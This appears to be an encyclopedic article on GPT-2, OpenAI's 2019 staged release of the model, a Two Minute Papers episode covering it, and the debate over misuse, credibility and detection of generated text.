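# Two Minute Papers' 2019 Episode on GPT-2 and OpenAI's Staged Release

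## GPT-2 and OpenAI's announcement of February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by doing so repeatedly. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, and a technical paper. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could produce several paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI withheld that version for fear of misuse and published a much smaller one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that the decision to withhold the model drew even more attention than the quality of its writing. Károly Zsolnai-Fehér covered GPT-2 on his YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, in a short episode titled "OpenAI GPT-2: An Almost Too Good Text Generator!"

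### How GPT-2 produces text

GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that went with the post, start from a standard identity. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the tokens before it:

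p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training means running the model on real text and adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. That token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, offered a simple test of what this involves: a trip to the beach cut short by bad… what? Grammar allows many words here. Choosing well also takes some knowledge of what ruins a day at the beach. Suppose a model has only four candidates, with these invented probabilities:

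| Candidate | Probability | After cutting to the top two |
|---|---|---|
| weather | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 |
| news | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 |
| dogs | 0.15 | dropped |
| fruit | 0.05 | dropped |

The probabilities of the two remaining tokens add up to 0.80, so the program divides each by 0.80 to make them sum to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.625 selects "weather", and a higher one selects "news". If the draw is 0.71, the program adds "news" to the sentence, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats the procedure for the next token. The story now probably continues with a phone call instead of a storm. One draw can change all the text that follows, so the same opening gives a different text on each run.

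This method is called top-k sampling, and here k = 2. With k = 1, the program always picks the most likely token. OpenAI used k = 40 for the samples it showcased. OpenAI's report from later that year, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes a second control, temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the choice less random, and near zero the output becomes deterministic and repetitive.

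The network that computes the probabilities is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Older designs compressed all the earlier text into one summary of fixed size. A transformer keeps a separate representation of each earlier token and computes which ones are relevant to predicting the next. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, told VentureBeat that after the word "mister", for example, the model can look back through the document for names likely to follow. But GPT-2 could look back over at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly a page.

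### WebText and the four sizes

Earlier language models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. OpenAI wanted more variety, but the big public crawls of the web contain much unintelligible material, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. Radford and colleagues instead relied on the users of Reddit, a link-sharing and discussion site. They collected every outbound link whose post had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of net approval, which they took as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny.

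That gave them 45 million links. They extracted the text, removed duplicates, did some further cleaning and left out links created after December 2017. They also removed Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it and training on test material would inflate the model's scores. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text.

OpenAI trained four models of the same design on this data. The paper uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest, or full, model, but people later used it for all four.

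| Parameters as given in the paper | Corrected count | Layers | Width of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1542M | 1558M | 48 | 1,600 |

The two columns of counts describe the same four models. OpenAI wrote in a notice on the page for the model's code that its original counts "were wrong due to an error", and by August 2019 it was using the new figures in its posts. The difference between the old and new counts grows roughly in proportion to the width of the layers. That would fit a miscount of the vocabulary table, which OpenAI had enlarged since the first GPT, but this is an inference from the numbers. Texts from early 2019 use 117M and 345M, later ones use 124M and 355M, and "1.5 billion" refers to the full model under either count.

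### What the paper measured

OpenAI tested the models zero-shot, meaning on tasks they had not been specifically trained on. OpenAI reasoned that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. For instance, an English article might quote a French phrase and then translate it, and a model has to learn a little translation to predict such pages well.

GPT-2 did best at predicting text, the task closest to its training. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each word. A perplexity of 20 is about as good as choosing blindly among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The full model set records on 7 of 8 datasets, even though many of the systems it beat had trained on those datasets. On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, it reached 35.76, beating the record of 46.54. On LAMBADA, which tests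 whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only with at least 50 tokens of context, perplexity fell from 99.8 to 8.6. Accuracy rose from 59.23% to 63.24%, but only after the researchers added a filter to exclude words unlikely to end a sentence. Without the filter, accuracy was 52.66%. GPT-2 missed the record only on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 42.16 against 21.8. That dataset shuffles its sentences, which destroys the long-range structure GPT-2 could use.

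Memorising test material helped GPT-2 a little but does not explain its record scores. Radford and colleagues checked for runs of eight words that appeared in both WebText and the test sets, and found an average overlap of 3.2%. Removing every overlapping LAMBADA example raised perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

Performance was much more uneven on tasks that people would recognise as useful.

CoQA tests reading comprehension through conversations about short documents. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, all trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. The best specialised system came close to the human score of 89. The researchers inspected GPT-2's answers and found that it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

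To test summarization, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article and kept the first three sentences the model produced. Its average score on ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, was 21.40. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55. Without "TL;DR:", the model's score fell to 15.03. A few characters of plain text could therefore prompt the model to summarize, though the summaries were poor and confused details such as the number of cars in a crash.

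In translating English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This was slightly worse than replacing words one by one from an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples. Even this surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data.

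GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly without a document to consult. Systems that could look things up got 30 to 50%. Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous marking.

Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice. The results mattered because scores generally rose with model size. The smallest model got no more than 1.0% of the factual questions right, and its LAMBADA accuracy was 46%. Jeffrey Wu, the paper's second author, told VentureBeat that the gains from scale might continue or level off; in February 2019 nobody at OpenAI knew which. Training such a model was also a serious undertaking then, but Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training one from scratch at around $20.

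### The unicorn story

Most people first encountered GPT-2 through its samples, the best known of which was a news story about unicorns. A person wrote a two-sentence prompt about a scientist who had found a herd of unicorns that spoke perfect English in an unexplored valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story for nine paragraphs. It invented and quoted a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, named the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and ended with Pérez recommending a DNA test. The news style and Pérez's name stay consistent throughout, but some details don't make sense. The unicorns have four horns, and they are described as visible from the air because they are close enough to touch.

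OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* labels this sample "10 tries", and the paper's caption calls it a "cherry pick of 10 samples", meaning that someone generated ten continuations and published the best. According to the labels on other samples, a report of stolen nuclear material took one try, a story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two, and a rant against recycling took 25. OpenAI said that about half of the samples were reasonable for topics common in the training data, and fewer for technical or obscure ones. It also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of subject, and descriptions of fires burning under water.

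The unicorn story is therefore evidence of what the full model could do when a person picked the best of several samples. How much that weakens the case for caution depends on the kind of misuse. A propagandist can also generate ten articles and keep the best one, but an operation that posts thousands of comments without anybody reading them would get only the model's average quality.

### What OpenAI released and withheld

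On 14 February OpenAI published the paper, the smallest model and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and WebText. Outsiders could not run or adapt the full model without its weights, the file of trained parameters. Several news outlets got temporary access for testing.

The post named four malicious uses:

- misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
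- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials or money

In a longer statement to VentureBeat, OpenAI added false financial news about particular companies, racist and sexist screeds, fake product reviews and political influence operations to its list of possible misuses. OpenAI had already trained a version of GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, and it let a user set the star rating and product category. Most of the list was still a forecast. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, estimated that the technology would take "one or two years" to mature into a tool for disinformation.

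OpenAI argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could reproduce the work at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences. It acknowledged in its post that some researchers had the means to do so. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was unsure the decision was right. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued over publishing work that others could abuse. It also cited its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Part of its reason for withholding the model was the hope of setting a precedent for later, more capable systems.

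OpenAI's February post did not announce a staged release, although accounts of the episode often say it did. In a staged release, a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies misuse between the steps. In the post, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model and did not promise to release it later. It committed only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised the post the next day, likewise mentioned the small model and no later ones. The term "staged release" appears in an update of May 2019, when OpenAI released the second-smallest model. By November, Solaiman and colleagues were describing the February decision as the first step of a staged process. That may well reflect what people inside the company intended, but OpenAI had not told the public so in February.

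## What the Two Minute Papers episode says

Zsolnai-Fehér published his episode on 15 April 2019, according to a dated list of the channel's videos on GitHub. By then, two months after OpenAI's announcement, only the smallest of the four models was public. The episode is consistent with that date, since near the end he explains why the video "came so late", and he also refers to an earlier video that the list dates to 6 April. He could therefore draw on two months of argument over the withheld model, but he could not have known about the further releases that began in May.

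A transcript collection on Hugging Face includes the full text of the episode. The transcript is evidently machine-generated, since it misspells a few words, including the host's name, but the meaning is nearly always clear.

### The channel and its maker

In 2019 Zsolnai-Fehér worked in a computer graphics lab at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. His master's thesis was about steering simulated smoke into a given shape, such as a bunny. Most episodes of Two Minute Papers present one research paper to a general audience, whom he greets as "Fellow Scholars". Many of the papers are about graphics, physics simulation or machine learning. In May 2016 he announced on his university site that the series had reached a million views within its first year. He said viewers' donations had freed him from worrying about money, though some episodes also had sponsors.

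The GPT-2 episode runs nearly eight minutes and spends more time on the benefits of scale than on the danger of misuse.

| Starts at | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | GPT-2's purpose and its training text | 85 seconds |
| 1:26 | The unicorn story and question answering | 80 seconds |
| 2:45 | Test results | 20 seconds |
| 3:04 | The "bitter lesson" and scaling | 2 minutes |
| 5:06 | OpenAI's decision to withhold the model | 75 seconds |
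| 6:20 | Further reading, the delay, a request for donations | 95 seconds |

### How he explains the model

Zsolnai-Fehér introduces GPT-2 as OpenAI's attempt to build a program that could answer questions, complete text, understand what it reads and summarise, with as little supervision as possible. So OpenAI let the program "read the internet" and learn the language by itself.

This is a fair statement of the paper's aim, but he never mentions the central step, which is that GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token. A viewer hears that the program read a great deal and could then do things, but not how the reading led to those abilities. He also leaves out the transformer, the 1.5 billion parameters and the fact that there were four models.

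"The internet" is too broad as well, since WebText held only pages that Reddit users had approved of. The host does convey the amount of text well by comparing it with a file of Shakespeare's works, which he says people often use to train small text-completion programs. He puts that file at about 5 megabytes and correctly calculates that 40 gigabytes is 8,000 times as much.

### The unicorn story and the test results

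He reads out the unicorn prompt and two sentences of GPT-2's continuation, which gives the animals a distinctive horn in the first sentence and four horns in the second. He responds with "Whoa!" and does not point out the contradiction. He adds at once that the text is "clearly not perfect", and that the program ran ten times and someone picked the best result. This matches OpenAI's label. A newsletter of the time, *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, also called the samples cherry-picked and remarked that they look extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating".

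The ten tries reflect only one kind of selection, though. Under the label "Criticism", the video's description links to an essay by Ryan Lowe. An article with the same title, KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), raises the problem of "meta-cherry picking", meaning that OpenAI may have tried many prompts before choosing which to display. The number of tries at the unicorn prompt does not show how many other prompts produced nothing worth showing. *OpenAI's GPT-2* still concludes that OpenAI met the usual standard for published work in the field, partly because it gave the number of tries for each showcased sample and released hundreds of raw ones. Zsolnai-Fehér does not mention the raw samples, which would have given his viewers a better idea of typical output.

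He correctly reports that GPT-2 achieved the best known results on "several" language modelling tasks, though this is an understatement, since it set records on seven of eight datasets. He is also right that it fell short of people at reading comprehension. But he treats reading comprehension and question answering as one test, when they were separate experiments. GPT-2 had a document to consult only in the first, and it did far worse in the second. His claim that GPT-2 can answer questions about a text quite competently applies only to the first, easier test, and even there it often relied on shortcuts. He does not mention its poor translation results.

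### The "bitter lesson"

Some articles, he says, had dismissed GPT-2 as nothing much new: the same problem in a more general form, with more computing power. He accepts the description and treats it as a point in GPT-2's favour. His argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a Canadian researcher known for work on reinforcement learning (training programs through reward). Zsolnai-Fehér had devoted the video of 6 April to it. Sutton's case has four steps:

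1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning and improves as computing power grows.

In the earlier video, he had tested the idea on examples from his own education. Built-in knowledge clearly helps with breaking a simple cipher, which a cryptography student who knows a little about English can do in under a second, because the most common symbol is probably E. His counterexample came from computer graphics. Path tracing, a simple method for simulating light, is in many ways inferior to the cleverer Metropolis light transport, but a modern graphics card can compute so many more rays with path tracing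 that it often gives better results. He saw GPT-2 as a similar case, because after decades of handcrafted techniques, a relatively simple network wrote lifelike articles with very little built-in linguistics.

OpenAI's account supports him on how GPT-2 came about. OpenAI called it "a direct scale-up" of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The 2019 test results only partly support him. GPT-2 could attempt more tasks than most other systems, as he says, but specialised systems still beat it by a wide margin on reading comprehension and translation. It was not yet known whether larger models would overtake them. Human judgement also still played a part, since Reddit's users had in effect chosen GPT-2's training text.

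He adds his own caution that not every learning method improves with more computing power, and points to a chart in which even GPT-2 "plateaus on the summarization task". Radford and colleagues were more optimistic in their abstract, which Let's Play Index's *GPT-2* reproduces. They wrote that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks", meaning that each doubling of the model's size should add a roughly constant amount to the score. He was right to tell viewers that summarization might be an exception, but OpenAI had tested only four model sizes, too few to show whether scores would rise again with larger models.

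### How he reports the withholding

Zsolnai-Fehér makes his clearest mistake when he says that OpenAI "opted to release a smaller part of the source code". OpenAI had released a smaller model, with its weights, and the code for sampling from it. Someone with the weights can generate text straight away, without having to gather the data and pay for the training as they would with only the source code. He evidently knows the difference between code and models, because he soon asks whether one should release "the full source code and models". But his viewers would not have learned from him that they could already run a version of GPT-2 themselves.

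He then asks what harm could come from a program that reads worse than a person does. He answers that GPT-2 may be below human level in quality but is far above it in speed, so it could write articles "with a chosen topic and sentiment all day long". He makes this argument without naming any of the four misuses on OpenAI's list. It fits spam better than convincing articles, which somebody would still have to pick out from the failures. Choosing the sentiment also took more work than he implies, because OpenAI had to train GPT-2 further for its demonstration with Amazon reviews.

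He correctly notes that the paper describes the model's design and that a top research group could probably reproduce the model. He does not mention OpenAI's reply that withholding it would at least give people time to discuss the issue.

The host doesn't say whether OpenAI should have released the full model, and calls the choice "a quite difficult question". He says researchers need to keep publishing papers and source code to advance science, but must also find ethical ways to do so, and that the subject deserves a conference-style meeting "or more". He may lean slightly towards openness, since he treats publication as the norm and asks how to go about it.

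He deliberately waited two months "until the dust settles" so that he could make a sufficiently informed video, and he accepted that he would lose views and revenue. His comments on the release seem to draw little on those two months. He mentions "a lot of feelings and intense discussion" but reports no critic's argument against withholding the model, leaving the objections to a link in the description. He may have added that link later. The description has a hashtag for GPT-3, a model he covered in August 2020, so he must have edited it after publishing the episode.

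He also omits that OpenAI said it was unsure of its decision and promised to discuss the strategy again within six months. More oddly, he does not mention OpenAI's "capped-profit" company, although such a company might have commercial reasons for keeping a model to itself. He had told viewers in his 6 April video that OpenAI, which he called a non-profit lab, had set up the company to compete with the likes of DeepMind.

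Waiting may have helped Zsolnai-Fehér strike a calmer tone than the technology press. The newsletter quoted above criticized the press's "fear-mongering headlines", one of which began "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous". His phrase "almost too good" is milder, and he presents misuse as a reason for discussion, without predicting disaster.

### Openness in his other episodes

In other 2019 episodes he was far less hesitant about open research. On 11 March he praised the researchers behind GANPaint, an AI image editor, for releasing their code and a public demo. Four days after the GPT-2 episode, he looked forward to the release of the source code for an NVIDIA program that turns rough sketches into photorealistic images, because "everyone" would then be able to make such images. He did not mention misuse in that episode, though a fake photograph can deceive people at least as easily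 as a fake article. In October he welcomed Google's release of the code for a football simulator and offered viewers the code from his own work on smoke.

Zsolnai-Fehér's episode of 11 October on deepfakes (AI-forged videos) is the closest parallel to the GPT-2 case. The researchers had built a large collection of real and manipulated videos and trained a detector on it. The detector far outperformed 204 human participants, who did about as well as chance on one common type of forgery. Zsolnai-Fehér took misuse seriously, and his remedy was to inform people. He called it "of utmost importance" to let people know that such techniques exist. He had also spoken about them at a NATO conference that year and, the year before, at the European Political Strategy Centre, a think tank inside the European Commission. The detector depended on researchers sharing forged material. By the same reasoning,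 a developer worried about fake text should publish many examples of it for others to study, but Zsolnai-Fehér did not draw that comparison in the GPT-2 episode.

In two episodes from early 2019, the host recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Both recommendations were paid advertising for the audiobook company Audible, so they are weak evidence of his own views. His choice of papers is better evidence that AI safety interested him. He began the year with a DeepMind paper on making AI systems act as their users intend, and in December he covered Safety Gym, OpenAI's tool for measuring how safely a program explores while it learns.

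Zsolnai-Fehér returned to GPT-2 on 30 September 2019, with an episode titled "OpenAI's GPT-2 Is Now Available". The title was premature, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model. It had released the second-largest version in August, which impressed a Next Web writer who had mocked the alarmed coverage in February (*This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*). Zsolnai-Fehér could now test GPT-2 himself on a public website. He entered the start of one of his own scripts, and GPT-2 continued with a history of Eastern Europe since 1989 "spanning four decades", though only three had passed. He then gave it an unfinished definition of wavelet turbulence, a smoke-simulation technique he admires. GPT-2 completed it by writing that this was "not at all what we are talking about", and he joked that he had caught it cheating on an exam. It then produced a passage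 on fluid simulation that left him "stunned".

He continued to like software that viewers can try for themselves. Near the end of a later episode on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, also transcribed on Hugging Face, he said "the best part" was that Whisper was open source and anyone could use it immediately.

### Other video explainers

Other video makers spent more time on GPT-2. In February the machine-learning podcast TWIML streamed a live panel on the release, which it published as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, spent 27 and a half minutes on the model and the "surrounding controversy", according to the description on Let's Play Index. Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, published four videos between 26 June and 24 July 2019, totalling 56 minutes by TheTVDB's running times.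 Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* (2019) recommended the series to a wider audience. In the second video, "Unicorn AI" (transcribed on VoiceTube), Rob Miles covers much of what Zsolnai-Fehér left out. He explains that GPT-2 writes one word after another, that its training text came from pages linked on Reddit, and that OpenAI tested it without training it on each task. He then uses the unicorn story to show how earlier text shapes these word choices. The Andes in the prompt make a Spanish surname and a university in La Paz likely, and GPT-2 doesn't return to the unicorns' English until six paragraphs in, about where a news story would. Miles also notices the unicorns' four horns. He is less careful with numbers, and says the previous best system had 345 million parameters, which is the paper's original figure for the second-smallest GPT-2. The last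 video, nine minutes long, is entirely about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. According to the summary in TheTVDB's *GPT-2* (2020), Miles suggests why the decision might have been more than a publicity stunt, which is closer to a defence of OpenAI than anything Zsolnai-Fehér offered in April.

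## The dispute over withholding GPT-2 and its release in steps, February to November 2019

Critics accused OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt within days of the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a research community split over whether the decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution or a stunt. Critics also doubted that withholding it would protect anyone, and some feared it would harm the practice of open publication in AI.

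### The charge of publicity-seeking

Zachary Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, called GPT-2 good work but "straight down the middle of the mainstream NLP research" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of language by computer). He expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, so he asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He also noted that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's blog post. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model early while researchers had not. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait.

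Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to Anandkumar that the company was worried about impersonation and fake news, and to Gardner that it wanted to start a conversation. A reader of Lipton's post defended OpenAI in the comments by citing its stated aim of allowing time for discussion. Lipton replied that addressing a question is different from answering it convincingly, and that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious discussion of misuse. But he granted that both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's staff had often talked about such dangers before. The embargo shows that OpenAI planned the coverage, but not that its worry was insincere.

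Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the coverage was deserved. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) says that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done at all. This is a good answer to Lipton's complaint about the news, but it also weakens OpenAI's case for withholding the model, because if the demonstration was the hard part, OpenAI had already made it public on the first day.

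### Openness as a defence

Hugh Zhang (2019), a language researcher at Stanford, made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to bomb materials because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, whereas people who know about photo editing are protected because they stop trusting photographs blindly. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures when few people knew this was possible, but Photoshop, which anyone can use, has done fairly little harm. Zhang expected fake text to do similarly little harm, provided the public got to know the technology well.

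His second argument was that other scientists can check a striking claim only if they have the code and the model. Zhang admitted that nobody seriously doubted OpenAI's results, but he worried that less trustworthy laboratories might copy the policy and that researchers would lose the ability to build directly on each other's work. He also thought the published samples were too incoherent to be useful to a malicious actor. This point was weakened somewhat when Alec Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcased stories.

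Eric Zelikman (2019) replied to him directly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman argued that photographs mostly support what people say in words, so a society that learns to distrust photographs can fall back on language, but it would have nothing comparable if it learned to distrust writing. He disliked all the ways he considered that people might adapt. Websites could verify every user, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, which would make echo chambers worse. Or they could write longer and more complex comments, which better models would soon imitate.

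Zelikman's main fear was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments on net neutrality sent to the US communications regulator had been recognizable because nearly all of them followed the same template. GPT-2 could write thousands of different ones, and its trouble with long texts would hardly matter because online comments are short. Astroturfing is a better example than fake news for the case against release, and Zhang's criticism of the unicorn story does not apply to it.

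### How much protection a delay could give

Howard estimated how much it would cost an imitator to reproduce the withheld model. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. That comes to roughly $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone in less of a hurry could buy 8 processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

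Howard drew two conflicting conclusions. First, another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to catch up, and he considered this time valuable. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn the people affected before publishing the details. Howard did not want AI researchers to make a habit of causing zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has had time to fix. Second, he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, for which $100,000 is a small sum. Small organisations that might use the model to detect and answer disinformation would be shut out. Howard did not settle the matter, saying, "Frankly, I don't know."

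Zelikman also conceded that the actors with the most to gain could train their own model, and he expected a copy to be online within months. He saw this as a reason to pass laws on the use of such models, and he thought withholding GPT-2 gave lawmakers some time to do so. Zhang would also accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. They therefore disagreed less in practice than their titles suggest. Zelikman objected to a fixed date because he did not believe that law and research norms would be ready after any set number of months.

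### Practising on a less dangerous model

The defence of withholding GPT-2 that depended least on the model being dangerous was that it would help researchers form good habits. Zelikman called the model "a good toy example" and argued that researchers should work out how to handle risky releases while mistakes still do little harm. In an essay quoted by Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, Ryan Lowe, then at McGill University, likewise wrote that the field "really, really needs to start talking openly" about ethical standards for release.

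Withholding GPT-2 as a practice run also kept it from people who would have used it well. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, told Zelikman that he was sad for the tinkerers who could not build things with it. He still considered the decision responsible, and said that colleagues who first favoured release tended to soften their views as they looked further into the risks.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example. By August, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large conversational model based on GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had withheld the large versions of Grover, their own news-writing model, and the startup AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. This suggests that one laboratory's example could influence others, as Zhang had feared. Whether that influence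 counts as success depends on whether the models were dangerous enough to justify withholding them.

### The release steps

OpenAI released the four models over almost nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI gave as its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | A much smaller model for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355M | Substantially lower risk than the full model; many others could already train one like it |
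| 20 August | 774M | Research with partners on misuse and benefits since the May release |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (full model) | Little gain in credibility over 774M; no strong evidence of misuse; help with detection; completing the experiment |

In May OpenAI wrote that training a model like the 355M version was "well within the reach of many actors already". It had also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, and the demand for good uses. At the same time it began sharing the two larger models with selected partners. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling setting, which let outsiders study the full model's writing without being able to run it.

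OpenAI's reasons for the August step are harder to follow. Two of the three findings in its post were that readers found GPT-2's text convincing and that detectors were not good enough. OpenAI said the evidence on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", yet it published the 774M model in the same post. The third finding, that laboratories could coordinate, was some reason to go slowly but not a reason for releasing the next model. OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and these replications probably mattered more. It planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless partners' findings or misuse of the 774M version changed its mind.

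OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported it the same day. Other developers had already released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this, and said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. So even by OpenAI's account, the last weeks of the delay offered little protection.

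### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with OpenAI from Cornell University, tested whether members of the public found GPT-2's news articles credible. In one group of readers, 72% did, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person generated the GPT-2 samples and selected some of them, as a disinformation operation might, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

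A later Cornell survey compared model sizes. Solaiman and colleagues report that about 200 people rated text from each of three models for credibility.

| Model | Mean credibility out of 10 | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last gain is small enough to be chance. If individual ratings typically varied by about 2 points (an assumption for illustration), the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be about 0.2. The gain from 355M to 774M would be more than three standard errors, and the gain from 774M to the full model would be slightly less than one.

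OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had one that was nearly as convincing. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but repeating it at every step could justify a large increase in risk through a series of small ones, because each release makes the next easier to justify. The 774M model had been a bigger jump, and OpenAI released it before this comparison was possible.

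### Whether machines could detect it

In May OpenAI published a simple detector that counted words and pairs of words. It had to sort an equal mix of human and GPT-2 texts, so guessing would have been right half the time. Solaiman and colleagues report that it was 88% accurate on the smallest model's output and 74% accurate on the full model's when the models sampled from their whole vocabulary. With top-k sampling at k = 40, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. Cutting off unlikely words makes individual samples read better, but it also makes the model overuse common words, which a detector can pick up.

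People did worse without help. In a test by its developers, another tool, GLTR, raised untrained readers' success at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. GLTR colours each word by how highly a language model ranked it as the next word. Human writers choose surprising words more often, so their texts look more varied in colour.

By November OpenAI had a much better detector, which identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. A website would still find it hard to use. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a site's million posts, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both generated and human posts. It would catch 9,500 generated posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy it would catch 9,990 generated posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones, so only 9% of its flags would be false. This is why OpenAI had said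 in August that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, meaning information about a post other than its text.

One argument for releasing GPT-2 was that defenders need the model itself. Grover's developers had found that Grover was the best detector of its own writing, which suggests that withholding a generator also withholds the best defence against it. But OpenAI got better results with a detector built on RoBERTa, a Facebook model of a different design, than with one built on a GPT-2 of similar size. A defender could train such a detector on published samples, without the generator's weights. However, OpenAI also found that detection was less accurate when the generator had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on chosen texts. An attacker can do this, and to prepare for it a defender needs a model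 to fine-tune as well.

### Extremist propaganda and the search for misuse

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute tested that kind of attack. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. Detectors had low accuracy on this material, though the center thought they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. The experiment shows that an extremist group with some technical skill could do this. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or whether such groups were short of propaganda.

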